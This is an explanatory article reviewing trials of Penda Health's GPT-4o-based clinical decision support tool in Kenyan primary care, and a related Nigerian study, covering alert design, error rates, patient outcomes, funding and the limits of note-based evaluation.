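*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the adjustments Penda made to the software. At first, it checked the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. The model also gave too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that standard. The green tick was also added later, because without it clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

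The model can use only what the clinician has typed. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicines, so the advice came too late to be of much use.

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the other half, the tool ran without showing its alerts. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts resolved only slightly more red alerts than those who couldn't. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved.

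Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians and showed each clinician how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to physicians who reviewed a random sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The reported figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool and about 57% of visits without it. During the first month, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3% and could easily have been due to chance.

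Those physicians saw only the notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write longer ones, so some of the apparent improvement in care may reflect better record-keeping. Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts could add to this effect, because it rewards them for clearing alerts even when the model is wrong. Two physicians who rated the same visit also often disagreed about whether it contained a treatment error (kappa = 0.22).

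The colours were informative but far from reliable, and a clinician who took a green tick as proof of safety would often have been wrong. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert, 54% of those that ended with yellow, and 34% of those that ended with green.

The tool also interrupted often. At the start of the study, about 45% of visits in the group with the tool had a red alert on the first check of at least one section. That share fell to 35% by the end, but stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Clinicians with the tool seem to have learned to avoid the problems that set off red alerts, or at least to write notes that didn't set them off.

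The study found no significant difference in how patients felt eight days after the visit. In the group with the tool, 3.8% of patients were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it, selected the physicians who rated the visits and employed several of the researchers.

### The randomised trial of AI Consult

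A more rigorous test of the effect on patients followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial, and two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

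The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a bad prescription. It occurred in 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

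The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups drew different proportions of their patients from each clinic. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

As in the earlier study, the notes improved. An expert panel was considerably more likely to rate the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But the trial found no clear improvement in the prescribing decisions it examined. Clinicians with the tool prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever, compared with 79% for clinicians without it, and the tool didn't significantly reduce inappropriate malaria treatment. Spending on antibiotics fell by about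 15 cents per patient, perhaps because clinicians chose cheaper drugs. That saving was more than the four cents the model cost to run.

The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, somewhat overstates the results. The trial provides good evidence that written plans improved, but weak evidence that prescribing improved and no clear evidence that patients were healthier.

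In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used a design that could help distinguish better notes from better care. Health workers at two clinics in Nigeria drafted a plan for each patient and could then revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinic examined and treated the same patients and compared the two plans without knowing which was which. A physician who has seen the patient can recognise a well-written plan for the wrong illness, which a reviewer with only the notes may miss. The researchers also used laboratory tests for common conditions.

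Bad advice doesn't seem to have been the main problem in Kenya. When the panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial, it judged GPT-4o's advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. A newer model would probably give better advice, since GPT-4o is far weaker than the best models available in late 2026.

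The panel considered the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians had followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of those cases, so 716 is not a count of wrong overrides. Many may have accepted the easy part of a recommendation and left out something important. A log that recorded only whether the clinician had responded to the alert would not show such omissions, and a filter trained on that log would not detect them.
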